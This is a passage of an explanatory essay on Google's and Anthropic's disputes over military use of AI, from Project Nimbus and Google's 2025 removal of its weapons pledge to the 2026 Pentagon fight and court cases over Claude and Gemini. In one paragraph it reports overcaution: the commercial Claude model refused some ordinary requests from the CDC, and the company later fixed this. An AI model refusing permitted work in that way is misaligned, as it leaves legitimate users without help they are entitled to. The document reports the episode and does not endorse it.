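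The 2021 letters also had far fewer signatures than the letter against Maven. Employees who disliked weapons work in general could all sign the Maven letter, but opposing Nimbus meant taking a side on Israel as well, which must have lost the campaign some support. Management therefore faced a smaller revolt, and the contract was much harder to leave. Google had also wanted the contract enough to accept unusually strict terms. This seems the most important of the three factors, since Google agreed to the terms before most of the protest began.

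Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows how much the contract could matter. That summer, the same three publications revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. In September, the company found that the unit had violated Microsoft's terms of service and cut off its access to some cloud and AI services.

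The Jerusalem Post, which is hostile to the Guardian's coverage, gives an explanation that agrees with the leaked Nimbus documents. Microsoft sold the services under a standard commercial contract that it could end on its own, and the data was stored outside Israel. Nimbus data is mostly in Israel, under a contract with heavy sanctions for leaving. But the pressure on Microsoft had only a partial effect. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon, and the Israeli army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers for other work.

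### The revision of 4 February 2025

In May 2024, while the Nimbus protests continued, The Intercept asked how Nimbus could be unrelated to weapons when Israel required two leading arms makers, Rafael and IAI, to use it. In an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk cited the company's pledge that it "will not design or deploy AI applications as weapons or weapons systems". Google deleted that pledge nine months later.

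Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, which covered surveillance, violations of international law and overall harm as well as weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, introduced the new AI Principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post about Google's annual report on the subject. They organised the principles under three headings: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". None of the three names a use that Google rules out.

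Google's principles still mention international law and human rights, but the commitment is weaker. Google had promised not to build technology whose purpose contravened them. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with them, as well as with "user goals" and social responsibility. The new promise is harder for outsiders to check because it commits Google to a process they can rarely see, whereas they could have compared a product with the old promise.

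Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that Google would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 list had contained almost the same test, but only as an exception to the entry on overall harm. The test did not apply to weapons, which Google had ruled out regardless of the benefits. Under the 2025 version, Google can apply it to weapons projects too.

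In the post, Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons for the update. AI had changed from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

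The first reason is a weak case for dropping the list. It is harder to predict how people will use a general-purpose model, but Google could still have refused to design a weapon, and according to the post, its product terms still prohibit some uses. The argument from competition supports the change more directly. If democracies need better military AI than their rivals, a leading laboratory's refusal to help makes that harder to achieve. But Hassabis and Manyika never mentioned weapons or the deletion, and when AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to the same post, according to the report carried by Fortune (2025).

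AFP noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The new administration may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all loosened their limits on military work or begun supplying defence agencies during 2024, so by February 2025 Google's list was stricter than its main competitors' rules.

### Objections and support

Several critics treated the deletion as a reversal of what the Maven protest had won. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, traced the AI Principles to the outcry over Maven and urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many activists and ethics researchers at the company. She predicted that Google would "probably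 now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025).

Human rights groups were more concerned with the weakness of voluntary promises. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argues that binding law is necessary because Google could abandon its own red lines so suddenly. The organisation was unsure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers could at least cite them. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi calls for legislation and the return of the ban, and warns that Google could now sell technology for software that generates targets. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating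 From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) describes the new reference to human rights as "almost meaningless".

Three Democratic U.S. senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February 2025 to ask why Google had removed the limits, whether it was already developing or deploying anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers before doing work that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They mentioned Maven only indirectly, as a contract that had caused an employee backlash.

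Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and left the company before Maven, welcomed the revision. A TechCrunch article, reposted by Kowatek as *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, contrasts him with Meredith Whittaker, a leader of the 2018 protests. Ng himself brought up Maven before an audience of military veterans, asking how an American company could refuse to help the people fighting for it. Jewish World Review reports that defence investors often describe the Maven protest as a turning point for the industry.

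Google was already helping in early 2025, so Ng's question doesn't describe its position very well. While the weapons pledge was still in force, the company held a share of JWCC and supplied Israel through Nimbus. The revision did not change either contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones, and the old rules might have allowed much of that work.

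Removing the pledge left Google free to design AI specifically for weapons and took away a written rule that employees could quote to management, as DeepMind staff had done nine months earlier. The rule had never bound Google as Nimbus did, because Google could delete it in a day without paying anyone. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, which led to the resignation described in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). By then, Google's AI Principles no longer contained a ban on weapons for the protesters to invoke.

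## The 2026 disputes over military use of Gemini and Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it had to accept any lawful use of Claude to join GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform. Google, which no longer had a written ban on weapons work, agreed to such terms for its Gemini models in April 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from all defence work.

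### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding each time. Both limits had always been in its usage policy for the military. The policy allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history from undisputed facts.

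Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. He supported the limit on surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate. For example, legal experts told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A contract for any lawful use would permit this practice.

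The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a use that broke the policy.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

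Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

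Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon issued its formal designations in early March, cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, has made the Pentagon's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do for them.

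Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, so the uncertainty had to come from something else, such as a contract dispute in the middle of an operation or a model trained to refuse certain requests. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Such refusals are a good reason to test a model carefully or buy another one, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in non-military work, as Hegseth did.

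### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban and had told the company "we are very close here". She added that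 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The government had already appealed Lin's March order. According to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026), the appeals court for California agreed in April to pause the appeal until the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled on the second designation.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson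 dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The two courts disagree about free speech as well as the wording of two statutes. Lin found a free speech violation, and the D.C. Circuit found none. Both rulings stand for now. Lin's protects Anthropic from the wider boycott, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own purchases, including those made through contractors.

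On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

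### Claude's removal from Maven

The Pentagon replaced Claude without needing to win in court. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models. He said the Maven Smart System had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that month that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

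Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He and Sankar had reasons to describe the change as easy, and neither offered measurements. The speed of the change is better evidence, since Palantir replaced Claude, which Maven's staff had used since late 2024, within about six months of Trump's order.

Michael also admitted that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers so that it always has access to the best model and no single company's terms can obstruct its work.

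### How the dispute compares with 2018

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was Maven's first director and Drew Cukor's superior when Google left the programme. Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, he wrote on social media that he sympathised with Anthropic, more than he had with Google in 2018, although people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side. He considered the company's two limits reasonable and did not think language models were ready for fully autonomous weapons.

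Shanahan had good reason to treat the cases differently. In 2018 employees pushed Google out of a programme that its executives wanted to stay in. Anthropic's executives set the limits themselves and wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

The two groups also objected to different things. Google's employees opposed software that marked vehicles in drone footage for a human analyst, whereas Anthropic did not object to Claude's role in Maven, which by then covered most of the process of finding and striking a target. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people according to Amnesty International. He did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but said that doing so would not have crossed Anthropic's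 limits. Most signers of the 2018 letter would probably have wanted a stricter rule.

The government's response was also far harsher in 2026. Google drew criticism for leaving Maven but kept the Pentagon as a customer, while Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million and had to go to court to keep its other customers. One explanation is that the Pentagon depended on Claude in a way it had never depended on Google's object detection. Alex Karp's complaint that companies should not override elected governments therefore has more force than it did in 2018, though the Pentagon's quick switch to other models weakens it.

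Tech workers took part in the 2026 dispute in support of another company's management. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting the company, so opposition to the designation extended beyond people who dislike military work.

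### Google's agreement for classified work

In late April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan reports that, under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Anthropic's policy mentions the same two dangers.

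Lawyers doubt that these words bind the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and the other clause permits government use for lawful purposes. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. Unlike the written limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, this term applies to the software itself.

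Bullock thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract at least seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Both comparisons are provisional, because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and, as Bullock noted, other clauses might undermine its assurances.

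Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. It has said little else about its reasons, but there is a serious case for the agreement. Hegseth's January order required companies to accept any lawful use of their AI in new Pentagon contracts. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had advanced AI on its classified networks whether or not Google agreed.

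Refusing the deal could also have been expensive for Google. About three weeks before the deal became public, the D.C. Circuit had left Anthropic's designation in place, despite Anthropic's evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Google's executives have a duty to take such risks seriously.

Google can defend the terms on principle as well. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued in 2025 that democracies should lead in AI and use it for their security. If so, it makes sense for an elected government to choose among the uses its laws allow. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons also requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Google would struggle to enforce a stricter contract on classified networks, where it can't see what users are doing, and Anthropic's limits had the same weakness.

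A binding limit would still have given Google grounds to object or leave if it learned of a breach, and the Pentagon could not have changed it alone, the way it can change its own directive. Surveillance law gives too little protection to support Google's argument, because buying data from brokers is legal.

### The staff letter and the departures

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal after news of it emerged. By early May the number had reached about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously. The researcher worried that people might use general-purpose models in ways that nobody had trained or tested them for. The researcher said that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but that contracts signed now could set the terms for more capable systems later.

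Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He complained that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Turner, Sofia Liguori and a Google director left the company in 2026. Gizmodo had counted about a dozen resignations over Maven in 2018, when Google was less than half as large.

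Alphabet had about 85,000 employees at the end of March 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. Dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees accounts for that growth.

| Letter | Signatures | Alphabet employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, early April 2018 | 3,100 | 85,000 | 3.6% |
| Maven, start of June 2018 | 4,000 | 85,000 | 4.7% |
| Gemini, late April 2026 | 600 | 190,000 | 0.3% |
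| Gemini, early May 2026 | 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.5% |

About one employee in 21 had signed the Maven letter by June 2018, compared with one in 190 for the Gemini letter. The number of signatures fell by three quarters, and the share of employees who signed fell by almost 90 percent. Even if the anonymous researcher's figure is too low by half, the difference would still be large.

A much smaller share of employees signed the 2026 letter than the Maven letter, but signatures don't measure how many employees disliked the deal. The Maven letter circulated for months after the press had exposed the contract. The 2026 figures come from the first days of a campaign that many staff had not heard of, and some who had may have been afraid to sign after Google fired about 50 people over the Nimbus protests. The figures also don't measure the signers' leverage. A few hundred researchers whom Google can't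 easily replace might worry its executives more than several thousand people in other jobs, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

### Why the staff had less influence

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, was not surprised that people working on general-purpose AI were uneasy, since they had not expected to work for a defence contractor. She pointed to layoffs, Google's tighter control of internal communication, and companies' wish to move money into AI, which they think may even replace engineers. She also said tech workers had never been well organised, because employers had usually treated them well.

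The DeepMind researcher likewise said that automation was reducing staff numbers across the industry and making protest harder. Alphabet as a whole has more than doubled its workforce since the Maven letter, so fear of future job losses could explain why protest is harder at Google, but a smaller staff can't.

Secrecy probably mattered more in the first weeks. The researcher said Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed the contract, and that an internal memo about military partnerships did not acknowledge the contract. The Maven protest, by contrast, began with an employee's post that colleagues across the company could read.

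OpenAI's experience suggests that public attention can still influence an AI company. Its Pentagon deal led customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal came later and got less attention, and the researcher suspected the company hoped people had moved on.

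Google's executives also had much more to lose by giving in than in 2018. The company lost one small contract by leaving Maven, but in 2026 its executives had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every defence contractor in the country. The DeepMind researcher's hopes were correspondingly modest. The Maven letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, while the researcher wanted to use the staff's "little leverage" to get management to commit to more transparency.
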